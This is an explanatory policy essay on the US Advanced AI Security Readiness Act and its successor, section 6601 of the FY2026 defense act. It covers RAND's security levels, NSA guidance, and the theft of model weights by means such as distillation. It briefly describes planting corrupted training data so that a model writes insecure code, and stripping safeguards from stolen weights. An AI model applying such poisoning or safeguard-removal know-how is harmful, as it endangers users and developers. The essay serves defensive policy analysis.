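# The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919)

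## Why Congress took up the theft of AI models, 2023 to mid-2025

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act (H.R. 3919) is a bipartisan US House bill that would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a playbook for guarding the most capable AI systems against theft by foreign states and other well-funded thieves. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks. The bill has stayed in the House Intelligence Committee since it was introduced on 11 June 2025, but a shorter provision on the same subject became law that December as section 6601 of the annual defense act.

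### What a thief could take

Developers train an AI model by using a large cluster of computers to adjust billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, or train it further, without paying for the original training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US policy research organization, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent for roughly 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), which it may be possible to infer from the weights, and computers to run the model on.

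According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a thief could also remove many of the developer's limits on a model's use and pass on an unrestricted copy, because those safeguards are in the weights or in layers closely tied to them.

Thieves can also target algorithmic insights, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. RAND published the study on 20 July 2026, a year after the House bill, and it is the fullest account of why these insights are worth stealing. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year from the same chips (2 to the power of 12/8 is about 2.8). At that rate, a developer whose methods were two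 years behind the leader's could get roughly eight times as much out of its existing hardware by stealing them, a considerable gain for a country that cannot freely buy the best chips.

Whether stolen weights or a stolen insight is worth more depends on the thief. Weights can be used immediately but provide only one model's abilities, while an insight can improve every model the thief later trains. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a chatbot on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a model, but could have made each later model much more useful, though they would still have needed chips, data and good engineers. So a national AI laboratory might well prefer the method, while a criminal group with a few servers would do better with the weights.

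Code falls somewhere between. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines and holds many insights in ready-to-use form. Nobody can memorize it, so a thief has to copy files, which gives defenders more to notice. But researchers work with code every day, and copies end up on their own machines.

Weights are easier to protect than ideas. The file for a leading model takes up terabytes, which makes copying slow and conspicuous. A company can keep it on a few guarded servers, and most employees who use the model never need to read the weights, so they can work through an interface that returns only answers. None of this protects an idea that fits into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop on insights thought that even the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat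 at a party.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed case of model weight theft as of December 2025. Leaks had occurred, however. RAND's 2024 study cited press reports on Meta and the French company Mistral as evidence that developers had permanently lost control of at least one leading model, and arguably two. The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has occurred, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

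### RAND's five security levels

Most of the debate's vocabulary comes from RAND's 2024 study. The research team, with Sella Nevo as first author, interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of the leading AI companies. The team listed 38 ways an attacker could steal model weights, in nine groups ranging from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. Experts then helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker. The team generally assigned a defense to the lowest security level meant to stop attackers who could plausibly use the method it blocks.

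| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Examples of measures for that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, basic encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Interfaces that hinder copying, an insider threat program |
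| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully isolated storage network, eight independent layers of defense |

Each level includes the measures of those below it. The SL4 limit on outgoing data shows how the size of the weights helps the defender. If a storage system can send out only one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file needs more than eleven days to leave, no matter how much of the software an attacker controls. Some experts thought this limit extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to normal work.

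The number of routes matters because a thief needs only one chain of them to succeed. Excellent network security does not protect against a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly guarded machine, or an employee who takes a bribe. Eight of the 38 routes were open to states but not to amateurs or criminals, so a company that planned only for ordinary crime might have overlooked them.

RAND wrote that "achieving SL5", the security level needed against the most capable states, "is currently not possible." Its team did not believe that anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. Some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist, and companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach SL5. That need for help is the study's strongest reason for involving a body like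 the NSA, but it rests on expert judgment, and the experts disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some interviewees believed that SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

Later work has mostly added to the framework rather than overturned it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues split the levels into two scales, one for weights and one for insights, and expanded the list of attack routes to 44. Six of these apply only to insights, such as drawing a researcher into conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Their main remedy is compartmentalization, so that few people ever know a whole method. At the top level this becomes very burdensome, with no remote work on the protected insights, travel restrictions, and living quarters on site. A company could reasonably protect its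 weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2.

The highest level, SL5, now has a written standard too. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version, a data center standard titled *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. Building to it remains difficult; two months later, *AI Security Priorities* still ranked protecting weights against top-tier attackers among the hardest problems in the field. Companies have loosely adopted RAND's scale. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that pledged security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for models that could give real help with weapons of mass destruction. The same developer recommended SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but only if the whole industry adopted it together. The condition is understandable, since a company that slows its own researchers down may fall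 behind competitors that do not. But it also means that voluntary action could stall at the level where theft by states becomes the concern.

### The NSA's AI Security Center

The NSA took up the subject before RAND finished its study. On 28 September 2023, its director, General Paul Nakasone, announced an Artificial Intelligence Security Center in a talk at the National Press Club in Washington. The decision followed an internal study that identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge, according to the Associated Press report *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). Nakasone argued that the NSA had "particular responsibilities" here because it already oversees the security of the government's most sensitive systems and has long-standing ties to defense contractors.

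The center was to combine the agency's scattered AI security work within its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the office that deals with private industry. It would use foreign intelligence to develop best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks for people outside the agency. Matishak, in *NSA is creating a hub for AI security, Nakasone says*, also reported that the new center would help companies understand threats to their intellectual property. Nakasone did not say who would run the new center or how large it might become.

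He defined AI security broadly, as protecting systems from "learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing", and added that foreign actors must not be able to steal American AI capabilities (Clark, 2023, *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*). Preventing theft was thus part of the center's purpose from the first day, but so was a rather different aim, ensuring that the military and its suppliers could adopt AI without someone tampering with it.

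When Congress wrote the center into law, the second concern got most of the words. It did so in section 6504 of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025*, the yearly law that directs the US intelligence agencies, which passed as part of the defense act in December 2024. The NSA director had 90 days to establish the center, which in practice gave a legal footing to an office that already existed. Congress assigned it two specific functions:

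- developing guidance to prevent or mitigate "counter-artificial intelligence" techniques
- promoting secure adoption of AI among managers of national security systems and defense contractors

A third clause allowed whatever other functions the director considers appropriate.

The first function uses the term counter-artificial intelligence, which Congress defined as techniques for extracting information about an AI system's behavior or characteristics, or for learning how to manipulate it, in order to undermine the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that system or an adjacent one. Querying a model thousands of times to reconstruct how it works fits this definition well, but bribing an engineer to copy the weights fits much less well, and most of RAND's 38 routes are closer to the bribe. The second function does not cover a commercial AI company unless it is also a defense contractor.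 The director could still have taken up the security of the leading AI companies under the catch-all clause, but section 6504 did not require him to.

An earlier Senate draft from June 2024, which the policy archive AGORA lists as *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 505*, included two provisions that Congress dropped from the final law. One would have created a subsidized test bed where outside researchers could study the security of companies' private models, with the companies' consent. The other would have had the center coordinate with the AI Safety Institute, then the government's main office for testing advanced models.

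The center has no fixed end date. The NSA director may close it from December 2027, three years after enactment, but must report the reasons to the congressional intelligence committees at least six months beforehand.

### DeepSeek and the unreleased models

Within weeks of that law, the Chinese company DeepSeek changed the tone of the discussion. Its models V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025, came close to the leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The best-known cost figure, $5.6 million, covered only V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments; analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Even so, the American lead was smaller than many people in Washington had thought.

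DeepSeek is an awkward example of AI model theft. It was accused of training V3 on the outputs of OpenAI's ChatGPT, a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. Distillation needs no access to the weights, so securing the servers that hold them does not prevent it as long as the public can use the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success at least partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation. A skeptic could fairly conclude that China was catching up through legitimate research and by copying publicly available outputs, and that securing weights would change little.

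Some replied that Washington was focusing on the wrong models. In the first half of 2025, Covino and Delaney argued in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece for the national security news site The Cipher Brief, that the real danger was the theft of models that companies were still testing or using only in-house. They cited estimates that China was seven to ten months behind. With so short a lag, stealing a model already on the market would gain a rival only a few months, but stealing next year's model might let it overtake the owner. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* likewise argues that a close follower would have to steal internal models soon after training, before their release, to take the lead.

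Covino and Delaney were especially worried about internal models that help with AI research, because these could speed up everything the thief built afterwards. They also argued that China could benefit from stealing a large model even if it lacked the chips to run it. DeepSeek had already transferred R1's reasoning ability to smaller, cheaper models, and it could do the same with a stolen American model to get around US controls on chip exports.

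This argument about incentives is fairly convincing, but the incidents that supported it involved knowledge and documents, which are the hardest things to lock away, rather than model weights. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of its designs. In 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. These incidents showed that determined people could get valuable material out of leading companies, and security specialists saw little sign that defenses were catching up. In *Security*, a talk of 30 May 2025 for the research group FAR.AI, the speaker warned that the leading laboratories were not on course even to have the option of SL5.

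Covino and Delaney did not think companies could close the gap alone. They wanted the government to find out what the companies' internal models could do, since Chinese hackers might otherwise know more about them than American officials did. They also wanted it to pass on intelligence about planned attacks quickly. And they asked the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to publish detailed voluntary guidelines for protecting unreleased models and keep them up to date. This was more specific than anything Section 6504 required of the NSA.

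## What the House bill of June 2025 would require

The House bill would give the NSA much of the work that Covino and Delaney had asked for. It would also give the agency a more unusual task, describing how the government might build advanced AI in its own secure setting. The sponsor, Darin LaHood, a Republican from Illinois, chaired the House Intelligence subcommittee on the NSA and cybersecurity, and his cosponsor Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey was the subcommittee's senior Democrat. The other two original cosponsors were John Moolenaar of Michigan, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, its senior Democrat, according to a press release from Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025).

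The House sent the bill to the Intelligence Committee, where three of its backers, LaHood, Gottheimer and Krishnamoorthi, were members, as the security blogger Patrick Coyle noted in *HR 3919 Introduced* (2025). U.S. Congress records show that two more Democrats signed on in the autumn, Eugene Vindman of Virginia on 17 October 2025 and Josh Harder of California on 19 November, the day two senators introduced a companion bill. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025) lists the referral of 11 June 2025 as the last action, and the bill was still in committee in U.S. Congress data from July 2026.

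### What the playbook would contain

The bill text published by Congress would require the NSA director, working through the AI Security Center, to develop an "AI Security Playbook" of strategies for defending certain advanced AI from theft. The playbook would be for the companies that build the models, which would change whom the center serves. Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'* reported that in late May 2025 the center released joint guidance on protecting the data in AI systems, aimed mainly at defense organizations and contractors that use AI.

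It would need five elements:

1. Vulnerabilities in advanced AI data centers and among leading developers, with a focus on weaknesses that ordinary computer systems lack or have in a milder form.
2. The components and information that would most help a thief to develop such AI, including models and core insights about training, running and engineering them.
3. Strategies to detect, prevent and respond to cyber threats.
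4. The levels of security, if any, at which the government would have to be substantially involved in developing or overseeing highly advanced AI.
5. An analysis of how the government would be involved, including a description of a hypothetical project to build such AI in a highly secure government setting.

Companies may be able to use the second element soonest. It would help a developer choose which methods to restrict to a few people, because the NSA may know from its intercepts what foreign laboratories lack.

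The third element is narrower than its sponsors said. Their press release promised "cyber and physical security strategies" and contingency plans. The bill would require strategies against cyber threats only. It never mentions physical security by name, and it mentions contingency plans and staff vetting only in connection with the hypothetical government project. The NSA could still cover bribery and break-ins, because its general duty is to defend against theft by any means. But these are among the main routes to theft that RAND identified, so it is odd that the drafters left them to the agency's discretion.

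Detailed methods and intelligence assessments could go into a classified annex, while an unclassified part would offer general guidelines and best practices to people outside government. Some secrecy makes sense, since a precise account of where AI companies are weakest would help anyone trying to steal from them. However, an engineer without a security clearance would get only the unclassified part, and the bill does not provide for clearing company staff to read the rest.

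While writing the playbook, the director would have to consult prominent AI developers and researchers of his choice. The NSA would review the companies' safety and security policies, interview experts, hold roundtables and visit the facilities where developers build AI, but the companies would not have to cooperate. Part of the purpose is to "assess and anticipate" what highly advanced systems can do, which would partly meet Covino and Delaney's wish that officials know about companies' internal models.

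The NSA would also have to work with a federally funded research and development center, an outside organization that the government funds to research its long-term problems. The bill calls for one that has studied how to secure AI models from states and other well-resourced attackers. The bill does not name RAND, but the description fits it, and RAND runs several such centers. Other centers could presumably help too. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* lists MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute among those with experience in AI and cybersecurity.

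All these contacts would be exempt from the federal law on advisory committees, which normally requires open meetings and public records. Companies would probably talk more frankly about their weaknesses in private, but outsiders would find it hard to learn which companies had influenced the advice.

Within 90 days of enactment, the director would have to send the House and Senate intelligence committees a progress report with an outline of the unwritten sections. A report on the playbook would be due within 270 days, with an unclassified version for industry and a version for the public. Read literally, the bill sets deadlines for these reports but not for the playbook itself. It also does not require the NSA to revise the playbook, although Covino and Delaney had wanted guidelines that stayed current. The lack of required updates is probably the worse flaw, because the field changes so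 fast.

### Which thefts count

Three definitions set the playbook's scope. They create no crime or penalty, so a gap in them would at worst lead the NSA to leave some danger out of its advice.

"Covered AI technologies" are advanced AI with critical capabilities that, in the director's judgment, would pose a grave national security threat if a threat actor acquired or stole them. The bill's examples are systems that match or exceed human experts in areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber offense, persuasion, research and self-improvement. The definition applies whether a company, the government or a partnership of the two developed the system.

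"Technology theft" is any unauthorized acquisition, replication or appropriation of this AI or its components, including model weights, architectures and core algorithmic insights. The means include hacking, insiders, "exploitation of public interfaces" and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or timing. "Threat actors" are states and "other highly resourced actors" capable of such theft.

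The bill leaves the director to judge which AI is covered. It sets no threshold of computing power or test scores and no procedure for deciding, and it does not require the director to publish the decision. This flexibility is useful because any fixed threshold would soon be out of date, but a developer could not tell from the text whether its model was covered. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Mythos was at least one obvious candidate. It outperformed people at some cybersecurity tasks, and the company gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*.

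Suppose an engineer copies the weights of a covered model onto a drive for a foreign intelligence service. The bill plainly applies, because its definitions cover weights, insiders and states. If she acts alone, perhaps to start a company or settle a grudge, she is still committing technology theft. But the playbook has to address only theft by threat actors, and she is hardly the kind of highly resourced actor that term describes. This gap matters little in practice, because the controls that would stop a recruited spy would mostly stop her too.

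Distillation is harder. Imagine that a state-backed firm opens thousands of accounts with an American chatbot, collects millions of answers and trains its own model on them. The sponsors clearly meant to include this, because their press release justified the bill by alleging that DeepSeek had "used illegal distillation techniques to steal insights" from American models. The bill's mention of public interfaces points the same way. Yet the word "distillation" appears nowhere in the bill, and a lawyer for the firm would have several arguments:

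- The firm never obtained the weights or the architecture, and a weaker imitation may not be a "replication" of the original.
- Paying for answers is ordinary use, while "exploitation" suggests abusing a flaw.
- The use was authorized, unless the company's terms forbid customers to train rival models on its answers.
- A model that anyone can already use is not the kind whose acquisition would be a grave threat.

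The last argument is stronger than it looks, because the director would have to find that a publicly available model was dangerous in foreign hands. The director could find this if, for instance, the copy lacked the original's safeguards. On balance, distilling a covered model in breach of the company's terms probably counts as theft under the bill. But the reference to public interfaces could also have been meant to cover other attacks, such as using queries to work out parts of a model's internal structure.

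The House bill's definition depends on whether copying was authorized, so the bill does not need to identify a law that DeepSeek broke. The sponsors' press release did not identify one either, though it supposed that DeepSeek had broken the law. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the Select Committee on China in April 2026 that DeepSeek's V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. This suggests copying, but it could also result from training on web pages full of ChatGPT's answers. Mahmood (2026) also quoted the committee's own 2025 finding that DeepSeek had very likely used "unlawful model distillation techniques". *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that addresses distillation more explicitly and assigns it to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's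 civilian standards agency.

The third case is a gang of three that steals an ordinary customer service model. The model is not a grave threat and the gang is not highly resourced, and either fact puts the theft outside the bill. If the same gang stole a covered model, it would be less clear whether the bill applied. The gang would have shown that it was capable of the theft, but the bill gives no budget or headcount at which a group becomes "highly resourced", whereas RAND's levels came with rough figures for both. The gang could then sell the model to a state, and the damage would be as great as if the state had stolen it.

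### The hypothetical government project

Security agencies often write guidance like the first three elements. The fourth and fifth are much more unusual, because they concern whether private companies can protect the most advanced AI at all, and what the government would do if they cannot.

Under element (4), the NSA would identify the levels of security that need substantial government involvement. The wording recalls RAND's security levels, but the bill does not adopt them. The NSA could define its own levels, or conclude that none of them needs substantial government involvement. It would also have to make clear what kind of involvement it meant, since the bill's phrase "development or oversight" could cover anything from sending inspectors to a company's data center to having federal employees train the model.

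Element (5) asks how the government would achieve those levels. The answer must describe a "hypothetical initiative" to build covered AI in a "highly secure governmental environment". At a minimum, the NSA would consider:

- cybersecurity, access controls and protection of model weights
- insider threats, including staff vetting and decisions on security clearances
- counterintelligence, and plans for emergencies

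Such a description could reveal a lot, as the example of security clearances shows. *America's Superintelligence Project*, an April 2025 study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, reported that a large fraction of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals (Harris and Harris (2025)). The government generally gives clearances only to US citizens. A project that followed the normal rules would therefore lose many of the people it needed, but relaxing the rules would create the risk the project was meant to avoid. The NSA would have to suggest a way to deal with this conflict.

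Readers could easily take these two elements as early planning for a state-run AI project, partly because others were already proposing one. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites that recommendation as a sign that the government may seek more control. Gladstone's study, published two months before the House bill, set out what a secure national project would take. The bill's definition of covered AI also includes systems that the government develops.

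Harris and Harris also give the best argument for doing this work early. They expect Washington to recognize the need for a national project abruptly. By then, the lead times for secure buildings and chips, often years, would be a serious obstacle. American data centers depend on Chinese components that could hide surveillance equipment, and replacing those suppliers would be slow. The study draws on more than 100 interviews, and its points about construction and supply are fairly easy to check. Its most alarming claim, that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading laboratories, is harder to check because it relies heavily on anonymous insiders and the public version has redactions.

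The bill would require the NSA to write an analysis, but it would not require anyone to build anything. It provides no site or budget for a project and no power to take over a company. One clause states that nothing in element (4) authorizes or requires regulatory or enforcement action. The clause does not mention element (5), but a description of a hypothetical project has little need for the same protection. Element (5) calls for an analysis of the levels identified under element (4), so if the NSA identified none, it is unclear whether it would still have to give Congress the project description.

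A real project would need other legal authority. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense, might be interpreted broadly enough to cover one, but notes that this is contested. The Cairo Review considers nationalization unlikely in the near term because it would raise difficult questions about compensation, intellectual property and the Constitution. It expects the companies to remain private while the government gains more influence over them, with secure facilities for selected models as a fairly late step. It treats a mention of "potential nationalization" in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn as contingency planning. The House bill can reasonably be read the same way, and the NSA's description could be as useful for a partnership with a private company as for a government takeover.

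The Cairo Review argues that the more Washington treats AI as an asset to deny to China, the more Beijing will see American laboratories as part of a national security project, and the more both governments will pull their laboratories closer. A published NSA description of a government AI facility, even if only a plan, would give Beijing another reason to see American laboratories that way.

The bill's list of topics also covers only theft. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project should have a board with binding authority over decisions such as training new models, thresholds at which work must stop, and protected channels for staff who disagree. Harris and Harris devote chapters to the chain of command and to whether people could control the resulting AI. The House bill does not require the NSA to consider any of this. The omission is defensible in a security bill, and an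 intelligence agency would be a strange choice to design the oversight of its own project. But a plan limited to preventing theft would leave out some of the hardest decisions.

### Support and objections

The sponsors presented the bill as part of a race with China. LaHood told Fox News that he started from the premise that China "has a plan to replace the United States", and that the American lead in AI was short. In February, he and Gottheimer had proposed banning DeepSeek's app for federal employees, according to Nextgov's *House bill would task NSA with developing AI security playbook* (2025). Moolenaar called AI a strategic asset, and Krishnamoorthi stressed that the NSA would map the vulnerabilities in American AI infrastructure.

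The bill would not restrict investment in China, although Fox News reported LaHood as saying that it would. It also would not implement cybersecurity standards, although the joint press release said it would protect AI by "implementing cybersecurity standards". The press release referred to the hypothetical government project only vaguely, as support for "potential United States secure development pathways". The trade publication MeriTalk described it more clearly, reporting that the NSA would lay out a hypothetical plan for securing the technology in tightly controlled government settings.

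Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, endorsed the bill the week it was introduced. The nonprofit's president, Brad Carson, called it a "first step toward hardening lab security" (MacKenzie, in *New Bill Would Create "AI Security Playbook"*). The group cited Gladstone's finding that fairly cheap attacks could disable top AI laboratories for months, although the House bill is about theft and does not mention sabotage. The organization With Honor Action, which supports military veterans in politics, endorsed both the House and Senate versions in November 2025.

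No prominent opponent seems to have come forward, but the bill has weaknesses. One, as Coyle noted, is that it authorizes no new funding, so the center would have to do the interviews, site visits and joint research with its existing staff and budget. But a study costs little compared with the protections it might recommend, and Congress sets the NSA's budget in other laws. The larger expense would come later, in developing the equipment that RAND had found missing, which the bill doesn't fund.

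A more serious objection is that companies could ignore the playbook. The bill places no duty on private developers, and AGORA classifies it as applying mainly to the government. A former OpenAI researcher, whom Harris and Harris quote anonymously, suggested that the company's leaders neglected security because better protection would slow them down and the government would punish them only lightly, if at all. He stressed that this was a guess. If he was right, voluntary guidance would change little. The best reply is that Congress cannot sensibly make rules compulsory before anyone knows which ones work. Coyle saw the playbook as a starting point for requirements that a later Congress, less hostile to regulation, might impose. That is a reasonable case for the bill, provided that Congress does later impose requirements.

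The bill gives the job to the NSA, which spies as well as protects. In April 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union sued the agency for studies and other records on how it uses AI and what this means for Americans' civil liberties, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*. The agency has also become a customer of the companies it would advise. The Cairo Review mentions reports from June 2026 that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. A company might hesitate to show its defenses to such an agency, and the public might wonder what else the two discussed in private. But a civilian agency could not easily match what the NSA has learned about foreign hackers through its own intelligence work. The bill also gives the NSA no right to enter a company's premises or demand its documents.

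Coyle thought the bill avoided most of what might have worried Republicans by leaving out money and regulation, and he expected some support from both parties in committee. He was less sure it could win the two-thirds majority required under the House's fast-track procedure.

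## How a shorter version became law, September to December 2025

The House bill never faced that vote, because the Intelligence Committee copied most of it into the yearly intelligence authorization bill. The text shrank over the next three months. The version that became law still requires the NSA to write and publish guidance on AI theft, but it drops the deadlines, the reports to Congress, the required talks with AI companies and the hypothetical government project.

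### The playbook in the intelligence bill

Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, introduced the authorization bill, H.R. 5167, on 8 September 2025. As introduced, the bill authorized spending and added a few standard clauses but contained nothing on AI, according to Bill Sponsor's copy of the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). On 10 September the committee replaced the whole text with a long substitute from Crawford, and the version it approved that day includes section 411, "AI security playbook".

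The House Intelligence Committee's report on the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) does not record who proposed the section. Crawford may have included it from the start, or members may have added it through one of two amendments that they adopted by voice vote, which the report does not describe. Gottheimer and Krishnamoorthi, two of the original sponsors of H.R. 3919, took part in the meeting. Democrats lost eight recorded votes on their own amendments, seven of them by 12 to 14, but the committee then approved the bill by unanimous consent, so any opposition to the playbook was not strong enough to hold up the larger bill.

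Section 411, as U.S. Congress published it in the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), is close to a copy of the House bill. It has the same five elements, including the hypothetical government project, and the same definitions. The committee made only a few changes:

- The progress report would be due after 180 days instead of 90, and the report on the playbook after a year instead of 270 days.
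- The NSA would consult other agencies as appropriate, including the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the AI Safety Institute was by then called.
- In the list of topics for the government project, "access control procedures" became "network access control procedures", and emergency response plans disappeared.

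The longer deadlines were sensible, given how many interviews and site visits the NSA was supposed to conduct. The edits to the project's list are harder to understand. Access control can mean locked doors and badges as well as passwords, so the new wording made a text that already said little about physical security focus even more on computer networks.

The committee's summaries left out the most unusual part of section 411, the government project. The committee report covers the section in two sentences, on strategies, consultation and reporting dates. A press release from the House Intelligence Committee (2025) did not mention the playbook. In it, the committee promised only to speed up the intelligence agencies' use of AI and improve security "on these systems", meaning the government's systems, not the companies' models.

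H.R. 5167 did not reach the House floor as a separate bill. The last action in LegiScan's *US HB5167* (2025) is the bill's placement on the House calendar on 28 November. By then the two intelligence committees were close to a joint text.

### The Senate bill

The Senate Intelligence Committee's own authorization bill, S. 2342, had started from a different idea. It would have had the AI Security Center set up a research test bed where the government could work on AI security with leading AI companies and researchers, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). This revived the test bed plan that Congress had dropped from the center's original statute a year earlier. The report's summary of the bill, dated July 2025, lists no playbook.

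On 19 November, two members of the Senate committee, Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced S. 3202, which was much closer to the House's idea. It had nearly the same name as the House bill, and Kelly's office called the two companion legislation in *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, but the senators had changed a good deal of the House version.

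The *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* calls for "security guidance" instead of a playbook and drops both elements about the government's own role, so the NSA would not have to decide which levels of security need government involvement or describe a secure government project. The senators kept most of the security measures the House bill listed for that project, but applied them to the guidance in general. The NSA would have to cover the protection of model weights, staff vetting and other defenses against insiders, network access, and counterintelligence. This is an improvement for AI companies, because the advice would apply to their own staff and networks.

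The Senate bill adds sabotage to theft, and covers both for AI systems and for the "artificial intelligence supply chain", which it defines to include training data, the computers that train and run models, and software frameworks. For example, a foreign intelligence service might slip corrupted examples into a dataset that an American company uses for training, so that the finished model writes insecure code for certain customers. The Senate bill would apply, but the House bill would not because the service has stolen nothing.

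The Senate bill would probably have given companies more usable advice, too. It requires detailed best practices in unclassified form, along with classified material for briefing service providers, whereas the House bill offers outsiders only "general guidelines". An engineer without a clearance could have learned much more from the Senate's version, though the NSA would still have decided how much detail was safe to release.

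The senators kept the interviews, roundtables and site visits. They limited the review of companies' security policies to publicly available documents. They also added national laboratories and university research centers to the bodies the NSA must work with. They left out the House bill's exemption from the law on advisory committees, so some of the roundtables might have had to be open to the public. The reporting dates, 180 and 365 days, were effectively the same as those in section 411.

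In their public statements, Kelly and Young talked about foreign adversaries and the American lead in technology, but did not explain why they had dropped the government project. As with the House bill, the announcement went slightly beyond the text, promising "contingency plans" that do not appear in the Senate bill.

### What section 6601 requires

The House voted on the final text when the Senate bill was only three weeks old. The House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025) announced that the House had passed the intelligence act on 10 December as an attachment to the annual defense act. The combined act became law on 18 December. Section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), "Artificial Intelligence security guidance", is the successor to the playbook.

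Section 6601 does not stand alone. It amends the AI Security Center's 2024 statute and gives the center one more function, developing guidance to defend AI "from technology theft by nation-state adversaries". This makes theft plainly part of the center's job, which its original functions had left in doubt. The guidance must identify:

1. Vulnerabilities in advanced AI, with a focus on cybersecurity risks and on problems peculiar to protecting AI from theft or sabotage by states.
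2. Parts of the supply chain, development process or product life cycle that would help a hostile state advance its own AI, or let it compromise AI systems.
3. Strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover from" states' cyber threats.

Much of this wording matches the Senate bill, including the references to sabotage and supply chains, but a phrase about contributing to an adversary's "progress" matches the House bill. The negotiators may have started from the Senate bill and borrowed from the House bill. Alternatively, Young and Kelly may have written their bill while the negotiations were already under way, in which case their bill and this wording could come from the same drafts.

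The five verbs in the third item are the core functions of a widely used cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so company security teams will recognize them. "Recover" suits sabotage better than theft, because a company can restore a damaged model from a backup but cannot get back weights that another government has already copied.

| | House bill | Senate bill | Section 6601 |
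|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | NSA director, through the AI Security Center | NSA director, through the AI Security Center | NSA director, as a function of the AI Security Center |
| AI covered | Advanced AI whose theft the director finds would be a grave national security threat | Same definition as the House bill | "Advanced" AI, with no definition |
| Adversaries | States and other highly resourced actors | States and other highly resourced actors, with a focus on foreign ones | States only |
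| Theft or sabotage | Theft | Both | Both, although the main duty mentions only theft |
| Government project | NSA must describe a hypothetical one | None | None |
| Contact with developers | Required | Required | Optional |
| Deadlines | 90 and 270 days | 180 and 365 days | None |
| Reports to Congress | Two | Two | None |
| Public version | Required | Required | Not required |

Without the House bill's definitions, the NSA could write guidance for a much wider group of companies, because the director no longer has to find that a model would be a grave threat in foreign hands before the guidance can cover it. Section 6601 also leaves "technology theft" undefined. It omits the House bill's long list of targets and methods, along with the reference to public interfaces that made distillation a plausible case of theft. The section doesn't specify whether distillation by a state-backed firm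 counts as theft, so the NSA could treat it as theft or ignore it.

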